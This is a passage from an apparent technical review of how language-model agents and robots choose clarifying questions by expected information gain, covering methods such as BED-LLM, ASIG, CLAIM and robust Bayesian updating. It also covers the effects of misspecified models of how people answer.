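The last row is slightly worse than plain prompting, so computing the gain from a poor belief can be worse than not computing it. The fourth row, uncertainty sampling, lost 13 points. It also saved no computation, because both terms of the formula use the same answer probabilities.

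In a second test, closer to ordinary use, the questioner had five multiple-choice questions to find out what films someone liked, and θ was a paragraph describing their taste. BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those from plain prompting, although prompting came closer here than in the game. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than prompting.

### Newer models

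The models in those tests are now old, and a newer one might choose good questions without the calculation. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from biology. The program in that study had to judge whether a hypothesis was true, such as one that a drug lowers a gene's activity, and chose which of 16 past experiments to look at first.

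Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than always saying 50 percent. They also overreacted to evidence. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller model to give better probabilities and used it to compute the expected information gain of each experiment. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 when any model was prompted to pick one directly. The trained model did no better than the others when it picked directly, so it needed the explicit calculation to benefit from its better probabilities.

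The advantage looks smaller when Igoe and colleagues measure the probability assigned to the correct conclusion, with their method only slightly ahead of a prompted Opus 5. The bit count may favour their method because a version of the trained model also calculated how many bits each choice had yielded. The test also used a table of laboratory results rather than a person, who could misunderstand the question.

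### Discarding or reweighting

In the kitchen example, the person may have meant the landlord's inspection but said "yes" because they would also be eating there. Discarding would then remove the correct hypothesis. BED-LLM can propose the inspection again later, but checking it against the same answer would normally reject it again. Reweighting keeps the inspection at a probability of 3 percent, which later answers can raise.

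In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) modified an earlier method that treats each answer as certain and removes every hypothesis that contradicts it. In their version, a contradicted hypothesis keeps 30 percent of the weight it would have had if it had fitted the answer. On a version of Twenty Questions with 111 possible targets, this raised the success rate from 60.4 to 90.1 percent. It also lengthened the average game from 7.2 to 12.8 questions, because each answer took less weight away from the hypotheses it contradicted.

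The softened version needs a stopping rule that accepts less than complete certainty. When it could stop only at complete certainty, it used nearly all 20 questions, because no answer could reduce an alternative's probability to zero. The 12.8-question average comes from a version that stopped at 80 percent certainty.

Arnould and colleagues also built a fuller method that estimates graded probabilities and plans several questions ahead. On murder mysteries, it found the culprit in 46 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for the softened method. It reached 82.9 percent on Twenty Questions, where the softened method was enough. Their program asks the model to write its probabilities as text. Many newer chat models do not expose their internal probabilities, and those that do often put nearly all the probability on one answer.

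### Training a model to ask

Computing the gain at every turn is slow. With 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions, the program needs 225 sets of answer probabilities before it can ask anything. The calculation can instead be done during training, so that the finished model writes a good question without computing the gain.

Hartmann and colleagues do this with a method called ASIG. The model being trained continues a game from the same point in eight different ways. Each continuation earns a reward for the expected information gain of its first question, plus a reward for guessing the target within three questions. Training then makes the better-scoring continuations more likely. At first the model rarely guessed at all, so for the first half of training they rewarded it only for guessing the target within three questions.

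On categories it had not seen in training, the 7-billion-parameter version more than doubled its success rate, while the 14-billion version improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG beat BED-LLM in two of the four comparisons and was 25 to 36 times faster. But in one comparison BED-LLM did worse than plain prompting, which never happened in the original study. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation of BED-LLM on different models, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method asks better questions. They also have not yet separated the effects of the information-gain reward and the reward for winning.

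The trained models then took the role of a doctor questioning a simulated patient. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, and it made fewer errors from stopping too soon. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1 to 54.2 percent, and it stopped too soon slightly more often. Training on the game therefore improved medical questioning slightly at best.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to ask questions for agents that handle shop and airline requests. The training data include the customer's true goal, so the reward can be the increase in that goal's log probability after the answer. In the kitchen example, if the person wanted the table laid, a "yes" to the meal question would raise that goal's probability from 0.25 to 0.49 and give a reward of 0.96 bits. If the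 true goals occur as often as the belief predicts, the average reward equals the expected information gain.

Task success rose from 15.4 percent without questions to 17.8 percent with a small model asking them, a gain of only about two tasks in each of two test sets, which had 115 and 50 tasks. The comparison with other rewards is more informative, since a model trained on another model's scores for its questions reached only 13.2 percent and asked more than twice as many questions. Across five different agents, the method improved success by an average of 3.7 percent.

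### Distilling a Bayesian agent

Both of those methods rely on a language model's own probabilities during training. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, instead used a conventional program as the teacher. This program has an explicit list or range of possibilities, updates its belief with an approximation to Bayes' rule and asks the question with the largest expected information gain. They recorded it solving thousands of puzzles, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate it.

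The three kinds of puzzle were working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after ten comparisons, and guessing a word from feedback on its letters. In one version of the training, the student copied only the teacher's questions and final decisions. In the other, it also wrote out the teacher's belief at each step.

| Puzzle | Untrained | Questions and decisions only | With written beliefs | Teacher |
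|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, all correct (%) | 0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Films, best one recommended (%) | 3.2 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 |
| Words, average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing the belief down mattered a lot for films but little for circuits, where the answers to the questions are most of the solution. On films, the student without written beliefs asked reasonably informative questions but could not turn the answers into a recommendation. When Li and colleagues gave its transcripts to a program that could, the program recovered most of the teacher's success.

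The choice of questions also mattered. Without written beliefs, students whose teacher asked random questions solved 50 percent of the circuits, while students of the information-gain teacher solved 92 percent. Students taught by a 70-billion-parameter language model solved none.

To see whether the students had learned a general skill, Li and colleagues trained them on two kinds of puzzle and tested them on the third:

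| Puzzle left out of training | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, all correct (%) | 0 | 0 | 92.0 |
| Films, best one recommended (%) | 2.2 | 2.8 | 34.5 |
| Words, average attempts | 30.55 | 29.96 | 3.37 |

The training did not help the students on new puzzles. On circuits, it made their questions worse. With 18 questions, the untrained model gathered enough information to identify the circuits in 46 percent of games, while the trained model did so in 5 percent. All the puzzles used the same format in this test, so the students did not fail because they lacked the right syntax. Li and colleagues also trained students directly to rank questions by information gain, and this did not transfer to a new puzzle either. Each result comes from a single training run, but the failure was consistent across all three puzzles.

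No study compares all three approaches on the same tasks. Distillation looks attractive for an assistant with one narrow job and a model of that job, such as recommending from a known catalogue, because the designer can check the teacher against exact calculations. For requests on any subject, computing the gain at each turn is slow but does not depend on trained behavior transferring to new subjects. ASIG falls in between, and its small improvement in medicine is hardly enough to show that a model trained on a game will ask good questions elsewhere.

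### Shopping and open-ended requests

Hypotheses are easy to list in a shop, where each one can be a product, such as a brand of shampoo. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) built a shopping assistant that works this way. It updates its belief exactly with Bayes' rule and uses the language model only to supply the probability of each answer for each product. It asked more informative questions than plain prompting or ReAct did, and it was more likely to find the product the customer preferred. The second result is more persuasive, since a method that maximises information gain should score well on that measure.

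For problems without a finite list, the same group's method keeps a small set of weighted hypotheses. After each observation, the language model revises some of them, and the program reweights them all, then drops unlikely ones and copies likely ones. This combines the two ways of updating in the kitchen example, though the group tested it on how people learn rules and categories rather than on shopping.

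*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) handles requests on any subject, such as "recommend some coffee shops", without listing hypotheses about the person. Five different language models each answer the request, and the program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If all five answers agree, the entropy is zero. If one differs from the other four, the entropy is 0.72 bits (0.50 nats), which is above the threshold of 0.45, so the program asks a question.

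The program generates three candidate questions and one simulated reply to each. The five models then answer again with each reply included, and the program chooses the question whose reply lowers the entropy most. Expected information gain averages over all possible replies, but each score here depends on only one, so the program could choose a question because its simulated reply happened to be unusually helpful.

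Yang and colleagues used this slow procedure to label about 10,000 examples and trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on them. On three test sets, the trained model asked about the right missing detail in 55, 72 and 62 percent of cases, with another language model judging which detail was right. When they chose the training questions without the entropy comparison, these figures fell to 43, 51 and 45 percent, while scores for deciding whether to ask changed much less, by 2 to 5 points. In comparisons with most other models, experts and ordinary users preferred the final system's responses more often than not, though ties were more common against the larger models.

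### Whose uncertainty is it?

CLAIM's entropy measures how much five models disagree, which is different from uncertainty about what the person wants. If someone asks for a short poem about the sea, the models will write five different poems and entropy will be high, but any of the poems might do, so there is no need to ask a question. If someone asks how much paracetamol they can take, all five may give the standard adult dose. Entropy is then low, even though the safe amount depends on the person's liver and a question is needed. Models can also disagree because they do not know a fact, and asking the person will not help.

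Yang and colleagues recognise the problem and add a second model that reads the request and judges whether something essential is missing. A third model decides between the two signals when they conflict. On one test set, training on the entropy signal alone gave 74.6 percent accuracy in deciding when to ask, compared with 79.6 percent for the combination.

Sampling hypotheses about the person, as BED-LLM does, comes closer to measuring the right uncertainty, but the entropy still depends on how many hypotheses the program lists and how the model words them. If three of six equally weighted hypotheses are different phrasings of "lay the table" and the program doesn't detect the repetition, that meaning gets half the weight. This makes an entropy threshold for asking hard to interpret. The ranking of questions is less sensitive to the number of hypotheses, but it still depends on which ones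 the model generates.

### Simulated users

In the tests of BED-LLM, CA-BED and ASIG, a language model answered the questions. Li and colleagues used a program that always answered correctly. When the questioner and answerer are copies of the same model, as in some of the BED-LLM tests, the estimated answer probabilities are almost guaranteed to be close to correct. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also paired different models, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. However, two different language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

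*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and showed little of the ambiguity or frustration of real customers. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) adds that prompt-only simulators struggle to stick to their assigned goal. This matters because the questioner is trying to infer a θ that is assumed to stay fixed.

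It is less clear whether simulated users exaggerate the benefit of choosing questions by information gain. A simulated user who answers every question clearly and patiently makes asking look more useful than it is. But *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists revealing information too early among the known faults of simulated users, and that makes good and bad questions look more alike. When Deng and colleagues trained a model with a simulated customer that revealed its goal in response to even a vague question, the model could earn high rewards without learning to ask anything specific. They switched to a stricter customer that gave details only when the question was specific and relevant.

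## When the robot is wrong about how people answer

In most of the simulations so far, people answered much as the robot assumed they would, which is almost guaranteed when one language model plays both the robot and the person. In a real kitchen the observation model, p(y | θ, q), may be wrong, and the error then affects both which question the robot asks and what it learns from the answer. The robot chooses a question by using these probabilities to predict the answers and the beliefs they would leave, then uses the same probabilities in Bayes' rule once the person has answered. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) make the same point in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* about scientists who use a model both to design an experiment and to interpret it.

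A wrong error rate can lead the robot to choose a worse question and then trust the answer too much. Suppose the robot assumes a 10 percent error rate for both "Is it A?" and "Is it A or D?", but people get the grouped question wrong 20 percent of the time. The robot asks the grouped question because it expects 0.53 bits from it and 0.51 from "Is it A?", although the grouped question really provides only 0.28. It then treats the answer as if it were right 90 percent of the time. Picking the highest score makes such mistakes more likely, because a question is more likely to rank first when its score is too high. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on expected information gain when the model may be wrong.

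### Too much trust and too little

The robot in the earlier example starts out considering mugs A and B equally likely, assumes independent errors 10 percent of the time, and is 98.8 percent sure of A after two "yes" answers. Each "yes" multiplies its odds of A by 9. If people are actually wrong 40 percent of the time, each "yes" should multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the robot should be 69 percent sure after two. It calculates that 0.095 bits of entropy remain, when the correct figure is 0.89. If it always stops once one mug is two answers ahead, it will fetch the wrong mug 31 percent of the time while expecting to do so about 1 percent of the time.

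Suppose the robot assumes that people answer wrongly 40 percent of the time, when the true rate is 10 percent. It needs eight agreeing answers to pass 95 percent certainty, although two would be enough. If it keeps asking until entropy falls below a threshold, it asks too many questions. With a query cost of 0.1 bits, it never asks, because it expects a question to yield only 0.03 bits when it would actually yield 0.53.

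The two mistakes do different amounts of damage. One way to measure this is the average change in the logarithm of the probability that the robot gives to the right mug, after one answer:

| Assumed error rate | Real error rate | Gain the robot expects (bits) | Average change in log probability of the right mug (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.03 | 0.20 |
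| 40% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A robot that trusts answers too little learns slowly, while one that trusts them too much ends up with a worse belief on average than if it had not asked. Neither mistake changes which of the two mugs it favors, because it favors A whenever "yes" answers outnumber "no" answers. The mistakes do harm by making its confidence too low or too high, and that confidence determines when it stops asking and whether it acts.

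### Treating rare answers as common

A robot can also go wrong in predicting answers while updating on them correctly. The cooking robot built by Ghose and colleagues assumes, for simplicity, that every possible answer to a question is equally likely. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each, for an entropy of 0.92 bits, and that answers are truthful:

| Question | Entropy after "yes" (bits) | Entropy after "no" (bits) | Score if answers are treated as equally likely (bits) | True gain (bits) |
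|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Is it C? | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The simplification reverses the ranking. A "yes" to "Is it C?" would remove all uncertainty, but its probability is only 0.1, and the simplified score weights it at one half. The score also overweights a "no" to "Is it A?", which is unlikely and would leave the robot undecided between B and C.

How much this matters depends on whether the robot can ask more questions. If it can ask only one, either choice gives it a 90 percent chance of fetching the right mug. If it must be certain, starting with A takes 1.2 questions on average and starting with C takes 1.9. In the earlier example of a cupboard with 17 mugs, where the usual mug has a probability of 0.9, the simplified score for "Is it your usual one?" is −1.13 bits, although the true gain is 0.47. A robot that rejected questions with negative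 scores would therefore skip its best one. Using the correct weights takes little extra computation, because the robot already has the numbers needed to calculate p(y | q).

### Errors that repeat

A robot that does not know the error rate can try to learn it along with θ. If it considers 10 and 40 percent equally likely, two "yes" answers make it 87 percent sure of A, which is between the two beliefs above. They also raise the probability of the lower error rate to 61 percent, because reliable people give the same answer twice more often.

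That reasoning fails if the errors share a cause. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the person has mixed up the two mugs, and they also misspeak 5 percent of the time. Each answer then has a 9.5 percent chance of being wrong. If the robot treats the errors as independent, its belief in A rises to 99.9 percent after three "yes" answers. The correct belief is 94.8 percent after two answers and can never pass 95 percent, however often the person repeats the answer. A robot that is also learning the error rate will take the consistent answers as a sign that this person is reliable. A differently worded question, such as "Is it the one by the sink?", would help much more than a third repetition.

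One of the simulations by Abdulsamad and colleagues shows the same problem on a larger scale. It imitates an A/B test, in which an experimenter shows two versions of something to two groups and counts the favorable responses. The model assumes that responses are independent, but in the simulated world a hidden shift affects everyone in a group. Counting more people in the group therefore gives a better estimate of the group's shifted rate, not of the underlying rate. Ordinary Bayesian updating was severely overconfident, and its ranges contained the true rates far less often than they should have.

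### When the right option is missing

In the example of the fifth mug, the one in the dishwasher, the robot became certain of the wrong mug because it assumed truthful answers. Allowing for errors does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot assumes a 10 percent error rate, asks about A, B, C and D in turn, and hears four truthful "no"s. One "no" has lowered each mug's probability and the other three have raised it, so the robot's belief is exactly what it was at the start, and it can repeat the same questions forever.

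Adding "none of these" to the list, with a starting probability of 5 percent, lets the robot recognize when none of the other options is right. That probability rises to 32 percent after one round of "no" answers and 81 percent after two.

The problem is harder to notice when the robot asks about features. Suppose the missing mug is blue and tall. On the robot's list, D is also blue and tall, A is red and tall, B is red and short, and C is blue and short. The robot asks "Is it blue?" and "Is it tall?" three times each, and the person truthfully says "yes" every time. The probability of D rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 0.08. With more questions, it approaches zero. By the robot's measure, the questions have worked almost perfectly, but it is nearly certain of the wrong mug. It can't detect the mistake from the answers because they all fit D.

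As answers accumulate, the robot's belief generally concentrates on whichever listed possibility predicts them best, even if none of the possibilities is right. Better questions only make this happen faster. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* compared rules for choosing questions. Even with the best rule, a learner limited to linear rewards stopped improving while it still got more than 10 percent of preferences wrong. A more flexible model kept improving with the same rule.

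In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue that tracking uncertainty is not enough, because it shows which possibility is most likely to be correct but not whether any of them is. Their robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β, where β measures how closely the person's behavior follows any of the listed preferences. If β is low for every value of θ, the list is probably missing something.

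In one test on a robot arm carrying a cup, the arm's only adjustable preference was how close to stay to the table, but the person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright. The standard method treated every push as evidence about the table, learned a preference the person did not have, and made the arm oscillate. The new method compares each push with the most efficient push that would have changed the cup's distance from the table by the same amount. A push mostly to one side is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so β is low, and the robot makes its update proportional to the probability that its model can explain the push. This largely eliminated the false learning. When the person was correcting the distance to the table, the new method learned as well as the standard one.

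The arm still did not learn to keep the cup upright, because it had no way to represent that preference. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing preference for slight noise, especially if its list of possibilities is rich enough to explain almost any single input. The robot then needs a lot of varied input to detect the missing preference, and Bobu and colleagues leave open how it should ask for that input. Expected information gain does not help, because it scores questions by how well they separate the possibilities already on the list.

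### People who do not see every option

A choice shows what a person prefers only relative to the alternatives they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

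They tested such mistakes on four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could, and the robot inferred how much they minded lava and how much they minded long routes. The robot's list of routes the person could have shown differed from the real list in various ways, with 24 cases of each kind. Regret below is the reward the robot lost compared with learning from the same demonstration with the correct list:

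| Could the person show the best route? | Routes the robot assumed were available | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one such case, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava and picked the slightly better one. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter, safer ones, but nothing worse. The robot therefore treated the demonstration as a choice of the worst available route and inferred that the person wanted both lava and a long walk, when the person wanted to avoid both.

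The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must if swapped pairs of lists are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either list. This offers limited reassurance because a given robot errs in only one direction, so the two effects don't cancel for that robot.

They also report that robots with too few routes on their list tended to be overconfident, and those with too many underconfident. The simplest case suggests the opposite, because a robot that thinks the person had only one possible route learns nothing from seeing it and stays as uncertain as before. The regret figures are therefore a safer guide than the confidence results.

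Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large list. *I Know What You Meant* recommends the reverse, and proves that underestimating what a person can do has a better worst case than overestimating it. In the table, assuming too many options was harmless on average when the person could demonstrate what they wanted, but not when they couldn't. This may explain the disagreement, because *I Know What You Meant* is about people who can't demonstrate what they want, such as someone struggling to steer a robot arm.

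Asking a person to compare two motions avoids much of this problem, because the robot knows which options it showed. The problem returns with an open question such as "Which mug would you like?" Someone who cannot see mug D may answer "A", but that isn't evidence that they prefer A to D.

People may also overlook part of what they are shown. Merker and colleagues told people which feature to focus on in each comparison, and their observation model assumed that the person then ignored every other feature. Their simulated people did so. In the user study, however, one participant liked balancing the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. If such people let other features affect their choice, the robot will misinterpret it. Even in simulation, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the learned reward peaked after a few of these focused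 questions and then declined, because the answers carried no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

### How much a small error can matter

No observation model of people will be exactly right, so a robot can be reliable only if small errors in the model cause only small errors in what it learns. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that this is usually, but not always, the case. They studied robots that pick the single reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, instead of keeping a full belief over possible rewards.

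Their negative result applies when people respond on a continuous scale. Suppose a person sets a slider between 0 and 1 to show how fast a robot should move, and people with one unusual taste tend to stop very close to 0.37. This habit affects so little of the scale that a model without it has only a tiny Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. But a setting of exactly 0.37 is strong evidence of the unusual taste, and a robot that doesn't know about the habit will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observations and any divergence, however small, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They consider such people unlikely, since the habit has to coincide exactly with the responses the robot observed.

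Yes-or-no answers can't have such a narrow quirk, but they have a similar weakness. Suppose a robot assumes one error in 100,000 answers when the real rate is one in 100. The divergence between the two is only 0.09 bits, but a single wrong answer shifts the robot's odds by a factor of about 100,000 instead of 99.

Their positive result requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. Under this condition,

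average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behavior

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, so a designer cannot take it for granted.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the inferred reward got gradually worse as the simulated people became more biased. The biases included short-sightedness, overconfidence about controlling a slippery environment, and inexperience with the task. They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The robot's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect player towards one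 trained to imitate these people. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only a single number, and the "real" behavior was itself a model averaged over 10 people. The robot also did not choose the data. If it had used the wrong model to pick its own questions, it could have drifted towards those the model handled worst.

Later theory shows more clearly how much the robot's conclusions depend on its model of the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still working out how to get what they want. If the robot assumes only that the person's average performance approaches the best possible, it can infer their favorite action in each situation but generally not how they rank the others. If it instead assumes the exponential choice formula used in preference learning, it can bound its error for the whole reward function. This stronger result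 depends on the formula, which, the paper points out, assumes that people know the value of every option perfectly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that, outside some very narrow domains, no realistic model of behavior will ever be free of such errors.

### Discounting every answer

The simplest protection is to let each answer count for less. The robot raises the probabilities in its observation model to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

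new belief in θ ∝ p(y | θ, q)^α × old belief in θ

For a robot choosing between two mugs and assuming 10 percent errors, this has the same effect as assuming a higher error rate:

| Power α | Equivalent error rate | Belief in A after two "yes" answers | Agreeing answers needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 98.8% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 21% | 93.3% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 90.0% | 3 |
| 0.18 | 40% | 69% | 8 |

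The setting in the last row fully protects the robot if the real error rate is 40 percent, but if the real rate is 10 percent, the robot needs eight agreeing answers instead of two. Discounting also helps with errors that repeat, since a power of one third makes three identical answers count as one. It can't add a missing mug to the list, and it doesn't help a robot that assumes truthful answers, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

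Abdulsamad and colleagues derive this update from a worst-case argument. They imagine an opponent who replaces the robot's model with the least informative alternative, as long as its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original stays within a set budget. A larger budget corresponds to a smaller α. The best response to this opponent is to update with the discounted rule and to choose the question with the highest

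robust gain(q) = [α ÷ (α − 1)] × log₂ Σ (Σ b(θ) × p(y | θ, q)^α)^(1/α)

where the outer sum runs over the answers and the inner sum over the values of θ. As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary expected information gain, and as α approaches zero, so does the robust gain. For "Is it A?" with two equally likely mugs and 10 percent errors, setting α to 0.5 lowers the score from 0.53 to 0.32 bits. When α is close to 1, the reduction is roughly proportional to how much the information varies from one outcome to another, so the rule penalises questions that pay off only with luck.

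They tested the method on two problems in which the assumed model was wrong, with 10,000 simulated experiments each. One was the A/B test. The other was fitting a straight line to measurements with more extreme errors than the model expected. The typical errors in the estimates were:

| Method | A/B test | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating, random designs | 0.109 | 0.682 |
| Ordinary updating, designs chosen by information gain | 0.106 | 0.257 |
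| Discounted updating, designs chosen by robust gain (best α tested) | 0.071 | 0.247 |

In the A/B test, choosing designs by ordinary information gain was barely better than choosing at random, and the robust method cut the error by a third. For the straight line, ordinary information gain was already very useful, and the robust method added little. The table slightly overstates the benefit of the robust method, because an experimenter would have to choose α before seeing any results.

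The worst-case rule can be too cautious. In a version of the A/B test with 100 participants, it assigned 41 people to one group at α = 1 but nobody to that group at α = 0.147 or below. At those lower values, the average error was still lower than at α = 1, except at 0.011, the smallest α tested, where it was higher. But an experiment that assigns nobody to one of the two versions is of little use for comparing them. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that the designs may be overly conservative, and they treat α as a subjective judgment about how far to trust the model.

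Barlas and colleagues reach a similar update by another route. In *generalised Bayesian inference*, a loss function replaces the observation model:

new belief in θ ∝ exp(−ω × loss(θ, q, y)) × old belief in θ

The learning rate ω sets how much the data count. If the loss is −log p(y | θ, q), the update is the discounted rule again, with ω as the power. Other losses can give less weight to suspicious data. One reduces the influence of measurements far from what the model predicts, but it requires numerical answers and a smooth model, so it cannot be used for choices between two options. The method scores each question by how far the update would move the belief, averaged with more weight on outcomes that are trustworthy under the loss.

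Of the four simulated problems, the one most like a robot asking a person questions was learning someone's preferences from 10 choices between pairs of baskets of goods. With ω set to 0.6, the method had low error when the model was right, when the data contained outliers and when the assumed noise was wrong. In a search for two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements, it matched the ordinary method when the model was right and beat it when there were outliers.

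In a drug study with only five measurements and ω set to 0.2, the robust method learned more slowly than the ordinary one when the model was right. When half the data could be outliers, the version with the outlier-resistant loss often did best, but the version that discounted every measurement got worse as data accumulated. Barlas and colleagues suspect that 0.2 was an unsuitable rate for that version. Few methods exist for choosing ω before any data arrive, which is a serious problem for a robot that may ask only two or three questions.

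### Questions that offset the model's errors

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, keep ordinary Bayesian updating and change only the choice of question. Their aim is accurate prediction in the situations where someone will use the model, and they split the squared prediction error into three parts:

(best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (learned − best)

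Here "best" is the prediction of the best model on the list, and "learned" is the prediction after training. Suppose the truth is 10 and the best model predicts 8. If the learned model predicts 7, the parts are 4, 1 and 4, for a total of 9. If it predicts 9, they are 4, 1 and −4, for a total of 1. The learned model's prediction differs from the best model's by the same amount in both cases, but in the second case the difference offsets the best model's error instead of adding to it.

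Their score, R-IDeA, multiplies expected information gain by two factors. The first is higher for questions that make the training examples more like the situations in which the model will be used. The second is higher where the learned model's predictions differ from those of another model, trained to approximate the unknown best model, because data there are more likely to offset errors. The designer therefore has to know where the model will be used and have a good approximation of the best model. The designer also has to tune the strength of both factors, and changing one affects the other.

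In three simulated problems with wrong models, R-IDeA predicted more accurately than ordinary information gain, random choice, or a version without the offsetting factor. One problem was fitting a straight line to a curve, where ordinary information gain does not favor the part of the curve that matters later. In the other two, a signal search and a drug study, R-IDeA did best even though its training examples were the least like the test situations, so the representativeness factor cannot explain its success there. Tang and colleagues attribute that success to the offsetting of errors.

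When the model is right, best and truth are the same, so the first and third parts vanish and the robot has no error to offset. The extra factor can then make it choose less informative questions for no benefit. Barlas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on R-IDeA, included it in their comparison. In their signal search, all but two of the methods performed alike when the model was right, and R-IDeA was one of the two. In their drug study with a wrong model, R-IDeA's error was so much higher than the others' that they left it off the graph. Their data contained outliers or unexpected noise, whereas Tang and colleagues' best-explained example had a model of the wrong shape. A remedy for one kind of wrong model may therefore do badly with another, and a robot that has just met someone can rarely identify which kind it has.

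## What the robot's questions tell the person

The robot's questions give the person much of their evidence about what it knows. For the four mugs with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule selects "Is it A or D?". The person may well conclude that the robot has narrowed the choice to A and D, even though it considers D the least likely mug and gives B and C a combined probability of 0.5. "Is it A?" would leave a more accurate impression and gain only 0.03 bits less information. The rule does not account for the person's impression because information gain about θ measures only how the answer changes the robot's belief.

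### A robot that looks confused

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm learning to put away dishes. From earlier answers, the robot has learned to stack the dishes, but it does not yet know how high above the table to carry them. It shows the person two motions and asks which is better. The most informative pair has the largest contrast in height. One motion stays low and stacks the dishes, while the other stays high throughout and so never stacks them. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer. But the person sees that the stacking also differs and concludes that the robot still does not know where the dishes go.

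The robot has a belief about θ, the person's preference weights, and the person has a belief about z, a summary of what the robot has learned. To calculate z, the robot samples weights from its belief, finds the best motion for each sample, and records the mean and standard deviation of every feature across those motions. For the dishes, stacking distance might have a mean and standard deviation of 0, while height might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

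The robot also needs a model of how people interpret questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the motions in a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

p(q | z) ∝ exp(−‖m(q) − z‖²)

where m(q) lists the means and deviations of the features across the motions shown. The person applies Bayes' rule to the last k questions and forgets earlier ones.

Suppose the person thinks the robot is equally likely to know about stacking, as above, or to be unsure, with a mean stacking distance of 0.4 and a deviation of 0.4. The informative pair has stacking distances of 0 and 0.8 and heights of 0.2 and 0.8. It fits the unsure robot exactly and lies at a squared distance of 0.32 from the robot that knows. If the constants of proportionality are equal, the person's probability that the robot knows, which is the truth, falls from 50 to 42 percent after one such question and to 28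 percent after three. If both motions instead stack the dishes, at the same two heights, that probability rises to 58 percent after one question and 72 percent after three.

Their robot chooses questions by a combined score:

score(q) = gain(q) + λ × (person's belief in the true z after hearing q)

When λ is zero, the robot chooses questions by the ordinary rule. When λ is very large, it chooses them only to show what it has learned. At values in between, it might show one motion that stays low and another that starts high and then comes down to stack the dishes.

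Habibian and colleagues prove that such a robot shifts towards revealing questions over time, because the information gain shrinks to zero while the second term does not. The proof assumes fixed preferences, consistent answers and a limited supply of questions. Without that limit, a robot that received error-free answers could keep halving a continuous range and gain one bit of information each time. The late questions in effect report the robot's progress to the person, who still has to spend effort answering them.

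### Do informative questions reveal anything?

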